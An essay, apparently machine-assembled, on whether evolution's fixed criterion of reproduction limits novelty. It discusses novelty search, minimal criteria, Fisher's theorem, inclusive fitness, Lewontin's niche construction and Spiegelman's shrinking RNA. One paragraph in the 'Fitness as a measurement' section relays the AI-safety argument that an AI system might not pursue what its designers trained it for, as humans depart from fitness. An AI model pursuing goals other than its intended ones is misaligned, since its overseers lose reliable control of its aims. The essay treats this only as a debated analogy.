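# Biological evolution as a test of whether a fixed objective limits novelty

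## The dispute over whether evolution has an objective

Natural selection is the process by which living populations become suited to their surroundings. It occurs when the members of a population vary, offspring tend to inherit the variations, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Sterelny's example in *Dawkins Vs. Gould* is the taipan, a venomous Australian snake. If taipans differ in how toxic their venom is, and the more venomous snakes survive and breed better, then over time taipans become more venomous. Nobody has to want toxic venom for this to happen. As Lewontin (1978) points out in *Adaptation*, which variants do better depends on the environment. Biologists therefore define fitness as the expected reproductive success of a type compared with its rivals in a given environment.

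Over about four billion years, evolution has produced bacteria, oak trees and whales. People who write search programs, which repeatedly generate candidates, keep some and vary those, have drawn opposite lessons from this. Some hold that evolution had no objective, and that pursuing one handicaps a search program. Others reply that evolution always had the same objective, reproduction, and that new forms kept appearing even though neither that objective nor the laws of physics changed. If they are right, a fixed objective need not limit novelty, which would matter for any search with a constant standard of success, including AI agents that rewrite their own code. Much of the disagreement, though, comes from how people use the word "objective".

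### Three meanings of "objective"

An objective can be a target, which is a particular end state that the designer of a search wants it to reach, such as the exit of a maze or a bridge that carries a given load. A search with a target can finish when it reaches that state.

An objective can also be a measure that ranks every candidate and that the search is meant to increase, such as a robot's walking speed. This is the strict sense of the term. Such a measure needs no end state, since a designer can ask for faster robots without having a particular speed in mind.

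Or it can be a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test that a candidate must pass to stay in the search. In a driving test, for example, a driver who barely passes gets the same licence as one who makes no mistakes.

On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist and one of the two main critics of objectives, defines an objective as a specific goal together with a measurement of progress towards it. By that definition evolution has no objective, because it has no goal to measure progress towards. Other writers go further and don't count even reproduction as an objective. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports experiments in which programs only survived and replicated, and describes the behavior that emerged as free of "any notion of reward or objectives".

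It is just as natural to think that evolution does have an objective. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, explains why it might seem so, without treating this as settled. Selection is largely competition, and competition has winners, so a standard of success is built into the process, much as winning is built into tennis. Someone who thinks this way will call reproduction a hidden objective, a fixed criterion that steers a search although nobody states it as the goal.

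These writers could agree on every fact about snakes and still disagree about whether evolution has an objective, because the word "objective" is ambiguous. The same ambiguity appears in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software. Thomas Ray, who created a world of self-copying programs named Tierra, wanted organisms to build their own offspring so that no programmer would have to write a rule for choosing parents. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes Ray's view that selection by such a rule "can never be as creative as natural selection", and also reports a reply that even in these worlds the programmer has to design some parts of reproduction in advance. A world without a written selection rule therefore still has a criterion for which programs reproduce.

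### Evolution as a search without an objective

Stanley and Joel Lehman, then both at the University of Central Florida, came to biology through a problem in evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection. These programs score each candidate with a formula, breed from the high scorers and repeat the process. The problem, called deception, is that the steps leading to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so the formula scores them badly and the program discards them. For example, a flatworm was an ancestor of human beings, but no formula that rewarded intelligence would have selected it.

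Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced their remedy, novelty search, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. It ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the current population and from an archive of earlier discoveries. The score is the average distance between the candidate's behavior and the most similar behaviors in those two groups. In 39 of 40 runs on one deceptive maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the exit, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40, according to *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, FoAM's reading notes on the pair's later book. Novelty search also fails as mazes get harder, but at a higher level of difficulty.

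In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that natural evolution is a search without an objective, partly because no final organism would complete it. Complex organisms also reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells, so if reproduction is the objective, the apparent progress toward complexity is a loss. Lehman and Stanley suggest that most innovation comes from founding new niches, or new ways of living, rather than from getting better at reproducing.

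The point about niches is probably the strongest of these, and biologists who study innovation make a similar distinction. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Hochberg and colleagues that separates performance innovations, which make an organism more efficient at what it already does, from niche innovations, which let it do something else and can lead to a burst of new species. A niche innovation can also create the conditions for the next one. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) gives the example of giraffes. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving, and although the rule "leave descendants" doesn't specify long necks, eating from treetops became another solution once trees existed.

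Lehman and Stanley also argue that new niches should bring complexity. There are only so many ways to live as a bacterium, so once organisms have filled the simple niches, a lineage must become more complex to live in a new way. In 2008 they went further and took up a view they called controversial, that selection can hinder the growth of complexity. They attribute this view to the biologist Michael Lynch and the artificial-life researcher Thomas Miconi. It holds that complexity accumulates largely as a by-product of random change, and that selection eliminates designs that might have developed further.

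Yet in their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley concede that evolution optimizes something. They write that it succeeds because it explores many ways of life while optimizing reproduction, a behavior "largely orthogonal" to what is interesting about its discoveries. Orthogonal here means that the two vary independently, so an observer who knows that a lineage reproduces well can infer almost nothing about whether it flies, photosynthesizes or does arithmetic. Their criticism applies to objectives that directly target what the designer admires, such as flight, rather than to objectives like reproduction.

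Stanley and Lehman (2015) brought the argument to general readers in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The opening chapter calls survival and reproduction evolution's "assumed objective", and the first of two case studies at the end of the book is titled "Reinterpreting Natural Evolution". Atomic Object's *A Review of "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned"* summarizes that study as describing evolution "operating inside certain constraints". A constraint in this sense is a minimal criterion. In *Review Essay*, the blogger kingcnut (2026) explains the connection using a variant of novelty search in which candidates must also pass a set of rules. In nature, the corresponding rule is that the organism must survive. On this reading, reproduction determines only which organisms stay in the search.

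The idea has since become part of the theory of open-ended search. In 2014, Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions as necessary for open-endedness. The first is a nontrivial minimal criterion that every individual must meet before it reproduces. Another is that new individuals should create new opportunities for meeting that criterion, as trees did for giraffes. These critics of objectives therefore consider a fixed test necessary.

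However, the minimal criterion is an incomplete account of what happens within a population, because it omits the ranking of organisms by how many offspring they leave. The less venomous taipans in Sterelny's example also reproduce, so they meet the criterion. If meeting it were all that counted, only chance would change the proportions of the two kinds of snake. Instead, the more venomous kind spreads because it leaves more offspring.

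### What slow breeding shows

In their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley say that the complexity people credit to selection is nearly always detrimental to fitness, because large organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells. They treat fitness as breeding speed and compare it across all of life. But fitness is relative to rivals within a population, so an elephant's fitness depends on how it does against other elephants, not against the bacteria in its gut.

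The difference also disappears if one counts survivors instead of births. *Inferring and Explaining* lays out Darwin's reasoning as a series of premises. Two of them are that every species is fertile enough to multiply exponentially if all its young bred, and that populations normally stay about the same size. Both can be true only if most potential offspring never breed. In a population of steady size, each parent is succeeded on average by one offspring that breeds (or each pair by two, in species with two sexes). A bacterium divides into two cells, and on average only one of them divides again. An elephant has a few calves over several decades, but the average is still one breeding offspring per parent.

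Any lineage that lasts, fast or slow, must average very close to one successor per parent over the long run. A population that averaged 1.01 would be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand generations, and one that averaged 0.99 would have almost vanished.

Selection acts on differences around that average. Suppose half of a population belongs to type A, whose members leave 1.05 surviving offspring each, and half to type B, whose members leave 0.95. The average is 1, so the population does not grow, but the ratio of A to B rises by a factor of 1.05/0.95, or about 1.105, in every generation. If A keeps that relative advantage, it makes up 73 per cent of the population after ten generations and more than 99 per cent after fifty. If the population size is still steady by then, a typical A leaves one surviving offspring, so the average is the same as it was before A replaced B.

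A type can even win by breeding slowly. A mutation that makes an animal bigger but reduces its number of births will spread if enough more of its young survive to make up for the fewer births. The type that doubles sooner is sure to take over only when rivals use the same resource and have room to multiply. Elephants and gut bacteria seldom compete with each other under those conditions.

Lehman and Stanley are right on a narrower but useful point, which is that reproductive success does not rank forms of life across niches. Elephants and bacteria both keep up their numbers, and no score puts one above the other, so the history that runs from single cells to elephants was not a climb up a scale of reproductive success. Selection still has a criterion, because ranking goes on all the time within each population. (Whether that ranking makes populations reproduce better in the long run is a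 question for the mathematics of population genetics.) Nor does the breeding rate of elephants settle how much of complexity selection explains. Lynch's doubts about that, and Stephen Jay Gould's about trends in the history of life, rest on other evidence.

### The argument from evolution to fixed objectives

The opposing case can be put in three steps.

1. Biological evolution has had one fixed criterion, reproduction, and has run under fixed physical laws.
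2. The novelty it produces is unbounded.
3. So a fixed criterion need not bound novelty.

Hardly anyone contests the part about physics. Packard and colleagues write that, as far as anyone knows, the physical, chemical and biological mechanisms at work today are the same as those in the past. Reproduction is easier to attack. A critic of (1) could try to show that what counts as reproducing has changed. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021), a proposal for growing AI through evolution, considers reproduction as one of the clearest candidates for an objective, but raises the difficulty that humans mix their genes with someone else's rather than copying themselves. The major transitions in evolution make the difficulty worse. Packard and colleagues describe these as transitions in which organisms that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger whole and can no longer do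 so. Afterwards, the whole reproduces instead.

A defender can answer that one rule held before and after: types that leave more descendants become more common. That seems correct, but a rule this general ranks nothing until the environment is specified. A long neck is of little use until there are tall trees. The rule has stayed fixed for four billion years, while the traits it favors have changed with every new competitor and food source. The exit of a maze is fixed in a much stronger sense. Lynch may also be right that selection did little of the creative work. In that case the rule would still have been constant, but "hidden objective" would be a poor name for it, because it would have had little influence on what evolved.

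The word "unbounded" in (2) is stronger than any record could support. It means that novelty has no upper limit, whereas "open-ended" means only that no limit has appeared over the period observed. Stanley and colleagues concede that "never" is a strong word for a process that never seems to end, and rest their case on several billion years of continual invention. Lewontin's most conservative guess in 1978 was that two billion species had appeared since the start of the Cambrian period, when most of the major animal groups arose, and Packard and colleagues cite an estimate of about a trillion species of microbe alone. Both numbers are large but finite. A planet with finite matter presumably has room for only finitely many kinds of organism, in which case (2), read strictly, is false.

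The argument also works if "unbounded" is weakened to "open-ended". The conclusion is then that a fixed criterion need not stop novelty over billions of years, which is still an interesting result. Packard and colleagues report that most scientists believe biological evolution is open-ended in roughly this sense.

Even the weaker premise could fail if new species kept appearing but new kinds of thing did not. Packard and colleagues describe a simple model by Arend Hintze that endlessly produces new entities that are statistically much alike, and nobody would call that creative. Packard and colleagues also note that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the idea of major transitions, thought there might be no more of them. If the fossil record showed basic innovations dwindling while minor variants multiplied, that would be strong evidence against (2), but a count of species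 would not reveal this pattern.

If both premises hold, a single case is enough to establish (3), because (3) says only "need not". The argument then fails only if "criterion" changes meaning between the first line and the last. If reproduction is merely a minimal criterion, the conclusion covers only minimal criteria. Lehman and Stanley already accept that conclusion, and it would not help anyone designing a ranking measure. The argument counts against them only to the extent that reproduction ranks organisms, and the taipan example shows that it does so within a population.

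The kind of ranking also matters. Lehman and Stanley argue that a single fixed goal is either deceptive, so the search gets stuck, or not deceptive, so innovation stops once the search reaches it. The second half of this dilemma assumes that the goal is reachable, but reproductive success relative to rivals is not. Type A in the example above gained nothing lasting in absolute terms, and the next improved type will have to beat type A. The first half also applies less strongly, because the evolution of neighboring populations may open a way out for a population stuck at a dead end. Novelty search also uses a relative ranking. Its formula never changes, but it ranks every candidate against what the search has already found, so a behavior that scores well today scores badly once others have copied it. Lehman and Stanley's own algorithm is therefore some evidence that a fixed measure can keep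 a search moving if the measure is relative. Neither the algorithm nor biology is evidence that a fixed measure of distance to a fixed exit can do so.

Because (3) claims only a possibility, not a general rule, it is compatible with many failures. Stanley and colleagues report that even sophisticated evolutionary algorithms stop producing anything new fairly quickly. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) still describes continuing open-ended evolution as difficult to produce in a model, and suggests there may be "profound philosophical or scientific blind spots" in the understanding of how nature does it. One success in nature counters the claim that a fixed criterion must end novelty, but it does not show that fixed criteria are usually harmless. Lehman and Stanley's thesis was also weaker than "must", since the 2011 chapter says that searching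 for a fixed objective "may" limit what a search can achieve.

Evolution in nature also had other features besides its criterion. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) lists five features as necessary for open-ended evolution. One is individuals that reproduce robustly. Others include parents able to produce offspring more complex than themselves and a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions. If this list is right, a system with the same criterion as nature could still stop producing novelty because it has nothing new to build.

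## Whether natural selection maximizes reproduction

Selection favors the members of a population that reproduce best, but biologists disagree about whether this makes populations better at reproducing over time, as selective breeding makes cows give more milk. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes ecology textbooks that assume selection maximizes fitness and base their predictions about animals on that assumption. Most population geneticists, who study mathematically how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify it.

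Mean fitness here means the average number of offspring, leaving out the effects of crowding. Dividing each type's reproductive success by the population average would make the mean 1 in every generation, so it could never rise or fall. Crowding has to be left out because it would hold the average number of offspring at one in any population of steady size.

### Four versions of the claim

The usual picture of selection as climbing comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape, in which each location is a possible genetic make-up of a population and the height is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill to the nearest peak. The picture combines two claims, that populations come to rest at peaks and that they move uphill. When ecologists say that selection maximizes fitness, they usually mean instead that individual animals behave as if each were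 trying to maximize its own fitness. Birch therefore distinguishes four claims. In the table below, an equilibrium is a state in which gene frequencies have stopped changing, and it is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

| | Where the population settles | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population toward higher mean fitness. |
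| Individual fitness | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the traits, among those feasible, that maximize its own fitness. | Away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population toward the point at which every organism has those traits. |

The claims about mean fitness are true in one simple case. Mean fitness rises until it reaches a peak if a single gene affects fitness, mates pair at random, types differ only in survival, and their survival does not depend on how common they are. If any of these conditions fails, the rise is no longer guaranteed. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls under selection alone and the population settles far from any peak. This happens because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. A version of a gene spreads if its present carriers do well,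 but their offspring may inherit it without the other genes that made it useful.

Populations can even settle in a fitness valley. For example, a bird species might eat seeds ranging from small to large, with medium seeds the most plentiful. Selection first favors medium beaks. Once nearly every bird has one, the birds compete so heavily for medium seeds that those with slightly larger or smaller beaks do better. Biologists call this state an evolutionary branching point, because the population can split there into lineages that evolve in different directions. This matters for novelty because a process that only climbed toward a fixed peak would not favor splitting one kind of bird into two.

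The sickle-cell gene is the standard counterexample to the claim that every organism ends up with its best available traits. People with two copies of the sickle version have severe anemia, people with one copy resist malaria, and people with none catch malaria easily. Suppose their fitnesses are 0.2, 1 and 0.9. Selection then holds the sickle version at one-ninth of all copies of the gene. Each parent passes on only one copy, so random mating keeps producing all three kinds of people. About 79 per cent have no sickle copy, 20 per cent have one and 1 per cent have two. Mean fitness is about 0.91, the highest these two versions of the gene allow with random mating, but about four in five people lack the fittest combination, which is one copy of each version.

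Selection does not move populations toward the best traits in contests that work like rock-paper-scissors. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote, and kill neighbors that have neither. A strain that makes only the antidote then outgrows the toxin makers, because it uses no resources to make the toxin. Once toxin makers are rare, a strain that makes neither substance takes over, because it doesn't use resources on the antidote either. Toxin makers can then invade again. Each strain is fitter than the one it replaces, but after three replacements the population is back where it began.

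A defender of the individual claims can answer that many awkward equilibria do not last. A new version of the sickle-cell gene that gave resistance without anemia, even in two copies, would spread until everyone had the best trait. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic detail, before it reaches a final one. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (Van Cleve, 2023) reviews mathematical work that supports this. In that work, equilibria that also resist invasion by new versions of genes match evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, no rare alternative does better.

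At a stable endpoint of evolution, each organism does as well as it can given what the others are doing. But as Birch points out, a population reaches that endpoint only if selection on the trait stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations arise, and theory alone can't guarantee either condition.

### Fisher's theorem and a population of cooperators

Organisms that each do as well as they can, given what the others do, may end up doing badly. Suppose that some organisms reproduce asexually and meet in random pairs. A cooperator gives its partner a benefit worth three offspring, at a cost to itself of one. A defector gives nothing. Without any cooperation, everyone has two offspring. If a share p of the population cooperates, then:

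- a cooperator's fitness is 1 + 3p
- a defector's fitness is 2 + 3p
- mean fitness is 2 + 2p

Mean fitness is highest, at 4, when everyone cooperates. But a defector has one more offspring than a cooperator whatever the value of p, so defectors spread.

If half the population cooperates (p = 0.5), cooperators have a fitness of 2.5, defectors have 3.5, and the mean is 3. In the next generation the share of cooperators is 0.5 × 2.5/3, or about 0.417, and selection alone has lowered mean fitness to about 2.83. If 99 per cent cooperate at the start, fewer than 1 per cent do so after 28 generations, and mean fitness has fallen from nearly 4 to just over 2. It stays there because this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Van Cleve shows that defection is the evolutionarily stable strategy in that game. When all defect, each organism is doing the best it can against the others, but mean fitness is lower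 than in any mixture of the two types.

This seems to contradict the best-known theorem in the field. In his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Variance, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, cannot be negative, so many readers thought Fisher had proved that mean fitness never falls. Price (1972) notes in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that Fisher compared the result to the second law of thermodynamics, and that exactly what Fisher meant had long been a mystery.

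Price's solution, as Birch explains it, was that the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness. To find this part, keep the effect of each gene on fitness at its value in the parents' generation and let only the frequencies change. For the cooperators, this means holding the two fitnesses at 2.5 and 3.5 while the share of cooperators drops to 0.417. The mean would then be about 3.083, a partial change of +0.083. The theorem gives the same number. Every individual's fitness lies 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.25, and 0.25 divided by the mean of 3 is 0.083. For populations with separate generations, the general statement is:

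partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

The rest of the change comes from the smaller share of cooperators, which leaves everyone with 3 × 0.083, or 0.25, fewer offspring than before. Combined with the gain of 0.083, this loss lowers mean fitness by 0.167, from 3 to 2.83. The loss is three times the gain at every value of p, so mean fitness falls in every generation until the cooperators are gone.

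The word "additive" matters in sexual species, whose members carry two copies of most genes. Fisher gave each version of a gene an average effect, β, chosen by least squares so that the sum of the effects of an individual's two copies predicts its fitness as closely as possible. If P is a version's frequency in one generation and P′ its frequency in the next, the partial change is twice the sum of (P′ − P)β over all versions. The additive variance is the variance of the predictions. It is zero at the sickle-cell equilibrium because neither version of the gene does better on average than the other, even though people in that population differ greatly in fitness.

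Everyone in this debate accepts the mathematics, but they disagree about whether the partial change is the part due to natural selection. Warren Ewens, the geneticist who brought Price's reading into the mainstream, denies that it is, and Birch agrees with him. Their reason applies to the cooperators. Everyone lost 0.25 offspring because cooperators became rarer, which happened only because of selection. Attributing the gain to selection and the loss to the environment therefore leaves out something that selection caused.

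The philosopher Samir Okasha once proposed a more cautious wording, in which the partial change is the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that this "environment" would have to include gene frequencies, which selection inevitably changes. Where genes or individuals interact, the claim describes something that never happens. Otherwise it adds nothing, because mean fitness was already known to rise in that simple case. Ewens has found another use for the theorem, because the partial change is the part one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

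Other biologists think Fisher was right about selection as well as about the algebra. Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that Fisher had a robust and simple intuition but explained it poorly. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses an example much like the cooperators, in which selection favors selfish individuals and the spread of selfishness then harms everyone. For Gardner, this is why the partial change is worth isolating. A biologist who expected individuals to act as if they were maximizing their own fitness would correctly predict more selfishness, while one who expected evolution to raise mean fitness would wrongly predict more cooperation.

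Gardner has the stronger argument about prediction. But reproduction meets only half of the strict definition of an objective. It ranks defectors above cooperators in every generation, but average reproduction, which a programmer would plot to check the search's progress, falls by half. Lehman and Stanley denied that reproductive success rose from one niche to the next over the history of life. The example of the cooperators shows that it may not rise within a single population either.

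### Organisms that act as if they had a goal

The objective may be found in organisms instead of populations. Gardner holds that Darwin explained what adaptations are for, and that organisms look designed to maximize their fitness. An organism can look this way even if it maximizes fitness imperfectly, just as a broken watch still looks like a device for telling the time. Biologists who assume this can work out which behavior would maximize an animal's fitness and compare it with what the animal does. A large mismatch usually means that they have misunderstood something about the animal, so they correct the model and try again.

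Grafen's Formal Darwinism project, which Birch examines in detail, is an attempt to give this way of thinking a mathematical foundation. It starts from an equation of Price's for how the frequency of a gene changes. If parents pass on their genes without bias, then:

change in a gene's frequency = covariance between carrying the gene and fitness ÷ mean fitness

The covariance is positive if carriers tend to be fitter than others. For the cooperators at p = 0.5 it is −0.25, and dividing by the mean of 3 gives the drop of 0.083 in their share. Grafen combines this equation with a tool from economics, the optimization program, which consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity to maximize. Two further notions connect them. There is scope for selection if some heritable quantity, real or hypothetical, would change on average in the next generation. There is potential for positive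 selection if some available strategy would spread if it were present. Grafen proves four links:

- If every individual acts optimally, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the optimum, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and every gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with success.
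- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual acts optimally.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show that evolution leads to optimal organisms. A population can be stable while scope and potential remain, as the sickle-cell population is, and it can be unstable when both are absent. Suppose that everyone carries one copy each of two versions of a gene, A and B, and that this is the best combination. There is no scope, because everyone is the same, and no potential, because no available strategy is better. Yet after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AA and a quarter are BB, so the population has left the optimum. Grafen has drawn attention to such cases and concedes that they may put the value of the links in doubt. The links also don't show that a series of improvements leads anywhere, because they are compatible with contests that go round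 in circles.

The proofs also assume that there is no mutation. Without mutation nothing new can arise, so the proofs are a poor guide to novelty, whatever they establish about optimality. They also assume that an organism's success does not depend on how common its rivals are, which excludes the cooperators. Andy Gardner and John Welch have suggested treating the current mix of rivals as part of the environment. The proofs then hold, but a strategy that is best in one generation may not be best in the next.

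The result changes again when relatives interact. Suppose that in the cooperator population half of all encounters are between members of the same clone and the rest are random. Cooperators now receive help more often than defectors do, which gives them an average of 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, extra offspring. This is more than the 1 offspring they lose by helping, so cooperation spreads, and mean fitness rises toward 4 instead of falling toward 2. The biologist William Hamilton found the general rule that a trait that reduces its bearer's offspring by c and increases its partner's by b spreads if rb > c, where r is a measure of relatedness.

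Hamilton also defined inclusive fitness, which leaves out the help an individual gets from others and adds its own effects on relatives, weighted by r. Gardner argues that organisms appear designed to maximize this quantity. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, finds that this has not been proven in general. Grafen's result for inclusive fitness requires that the effects of different partners simply add up. Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset have shown that in social settings, many other quantities could also be the one that organisms appear to maximize.

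Birch suggests that biologists ask under what conditions selection maximizes fitness, instead of looking for one principle that always holds. If a trait is close to optimal, that is a clue that such conditions held in its past. The example of the cooperators seems to support this approach, since the same rule of selection halves mean fitness when partners meet at random and doubles it when enough of them are clones. Bacteria in a flask, whose measured fitness relative to their ancestor keeps rising, may come close to meeting the conditions.

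Evolution need not have a goal, even where organisms act as if they had one. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) thinks that Darwinism rules out a goal for the evolutionary process but often justifies talk of what an organism is trying to do. It does so when the organism shows "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to its fitness. Most organisms come close, but some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that stop them from producing any sperm with a Y. This helps the X chromosome but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm.

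Parasites can also divide an organism's purposes. An ant that carries a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat the ant. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha warns that a biologist who treated the fly or the ant as fully unified would fail to understand its behavior. The defectors have no such internal conflict. One can describe each as pursuing its own reproduction, yet every member of the population ends up with fewer offspring than it would have among cooperators.

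### Fitness as a measurement

Some writers on AI safety argue that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness, that people nevertheless use contraception, and that an AI system might likewise fail to pursue what its designers trained it for. Others reject the first premise. They hold that fitness only measures how strongly selection favors whatever traits it is favoring at the time, and is not itself what selection selects for.

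Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and mostly lets pale ones mate. Genes for paleness then have higher fitness than genes for darkness, and as they spread, the mean fitness of the moths rises. But the breeder wanted pale moths, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness, since a preference for dark moths would have raised the fitness of dark ones just as easily. The arithmetic is the same if birds determine which moths survive.

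Predation by birds favored different colors of peppered moth at different times and places. Lewontin describes how air pollution in industrial England killed the lichens on tree trunks, and how dark moths, which birds could not easily see on the bare bark, largely replaced the pale form in the late nineteenth century. In rural Wales, where lichens still covered the bark, the pale form predominated. The critics conclude that selection had opposite targets in the two settings, and that using the single word "fitness" for both hides the difference.

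*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this view. It examines four definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. That would explain why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

One reply compares evolution with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic may win early in training, when opponents are weak, and lose later, after opponents have learned to answer it. The objective stays the same because training rewards wins throughout. The critics respond that all winning positions in Go share a feature, which is that the winner holds more territory, whereas in the toxin cycle selection favors a trait and then favors its absence.

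The comparison with Go still holds despite this response, because one can count descendants without understanding toxins, just as one can count territory without understanding tactics. A better reason to separate the two cases is that later versions of AlphaGo generally beat earlier ones, so the wins added up to a lasting gain in skill. In the toxin cycle, the strain that wins today is the one that lost two replacements ago.

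Other replies concern people instead of selection. A man could easily have hundreds of children by donating sperm, but hardly any men do. So what people want now differs from what would maximize their reproduction, whether or not evolution ever had a single target. The critics answer that no one's ancestors had sperm banks, and that people still want most of the things that selection made their ancestors want, including children. This disagreement is about what evolved minds pursue, and it doesn't settle whether reproduction was the criterion all along.

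### Fixed form and fixed content

Separating the form of a criterion from its content makes the disagreement over the moths easier to settle. The form, "leave more copies than your rivals," was the same in the sooty woods and the clean ones. The content is whatever traits achieve this in a given place, such as dark wings on dark bark. A running race also fixes only the form. Whoever finishes first wins, and how fast that person has to run depends on who else has entered. A club that admits anyone who can run a mile in under five minutes fixes the content as well.

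The traits that help organisms reproduce would change even if organisms were passive, because climates change. Lewontin adds that organisms themselves also change which traits help. Nobody can list in advance the problems an environment poses, although the usual account of adaptation treats organisms as finding solutions to them. One could describe endless ways of life that no organism has taken up. For example, snakes live in grass, but none of them eats it. Biologists identify a niche by observing the organism that occupies it.

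Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, give the example of thrushes that break snail shells against stones. Stones at the foot of a tree are part of the thrush's environment but not that of the woodpecker, which works on the bark above them. Breaking snail shells became a problem for thrushes only because they had evolved to eat snails. Similarly, hard ground alone does not explain the horse's hoof, since rabbits, kangaroos and grasshoppers cross the same ground without hooves. Hooves suit an animal of a certain size that runs on four legs.

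Organisms also change the physical environment in which their descendants compete. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow under them, and hardwoods replace them. Photosynthesis produced the oxygen in the atmosphere, so land animals now need traits for living in a gas that other organisms made, a problem the earliest cells did not face. *Moving away from misleading metaphors* reports Lewontin's comparison of a fitness landscape to a trampoline, whose surface moves as one walks across it. In the cooperator population, selection raises fitness by 0.083 while the sinking surface lowers it by 0.25.

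If the environment keeps changing like this, an old species should be no safer from extinction than a new one. Leigh Van Valen studied fossils of sea urchins and clams and found that, within each group, a genus's chance of dying out did not depend on how long it had already lasted. Van Valen named the explanation the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Lewontin reads the data as a sign that selection lets species keep up with a changing environment without improving their chances of survival.

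Some problems do seem to exist before anything solves them. Australia has marsupials that look much like wolves, moles and rats, although the marsupials evolved separately. Insects, birds and bats each evolved wings from different body parts. Levins and Lewontin concede that this convergence needs an explanation if niches do not exist independently of organisms. They also point out that no marsupial whales or bats evolved, so similar conditions do not always lead to similar animals.

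Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, argue that although organisms and environments affect each other, they do not adapt to each other, because only organisms change in a direction that raises individual fitness. The shade under a pine affects which seedlings succeed, but the shade does not get better at anything. This is compatible with Lewontin's main point, since organisms can change the content of the criterion even if the environment has no criterion of its own.

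The argument from evolution assumes that life has had one fixed criterion. Only the form of that criterion has been fixed while its content has changed, and a fixed form does not ensure that the content will ever be new. The toxin cycle, for example, follows the same rule as the rest of life but could repeat forever with three strains. Lewontin finds a similar gap in the Red Queen hypothesis, which does not explain why species that merely keep up with their surroundings would move from water to land or from land into the air. Those moves required ways of living that no organism had tried, and mutations that made them possible.

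## RNA molecules copied in a test tube

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, and some viruses use it instead of DNA to carry their genes. RNA can multiply outside a cell if it has the right enzyme and a supply of building blocks, so experimenters can study selection on bare molecules that persist only if the enzyme copies them. Two experiments, from 1967 and 2022, selected RNA in this way using versions of the same enzyme. In the first, the RNA lost most of its length. In the second, one kind of RNA gave rise to five, some of which could not multiply without the others.

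### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, began with RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature the virus can't spread unless its RNA encodes a protein coat and part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the test tube the experimenters supplied purified replicase, so the RNA needed only the sequences that the enzyme recognizes. They wanted to know what would happen if the molecules only had to obey "the Biblical injunction, multiply", and do so as rapidly as possible.

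They let the first reaction run for 20 minutes, then moved a small sample into a tube of fresh enzyme and building blocks. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the reaction time to 5 minutes along the way to keep favoring the molecules that multiplied fastest. Copying speed was therefore an objective in the strict sense.

After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it was only 17 per cent of its original length. The total amount of RNA now grew 2.6 times as fast as at the start, so the number of these shorter molecules grew about 15 times as fast (2.6 ÷ 0.17). Shortening alone would explain roughly a sixfold gain, so Mills and colleagues inferred that the RNA had also come to interact more efficiently with the enzyme. Random fragments of the viral RNA could not complete the copying process, so selection had done more than break the molecule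 up.

Critics of fixed objectives would expect this result. The experimenters selected for fast copying, and the RNA came to copy faster but lost nearly everything that had made it a virus.

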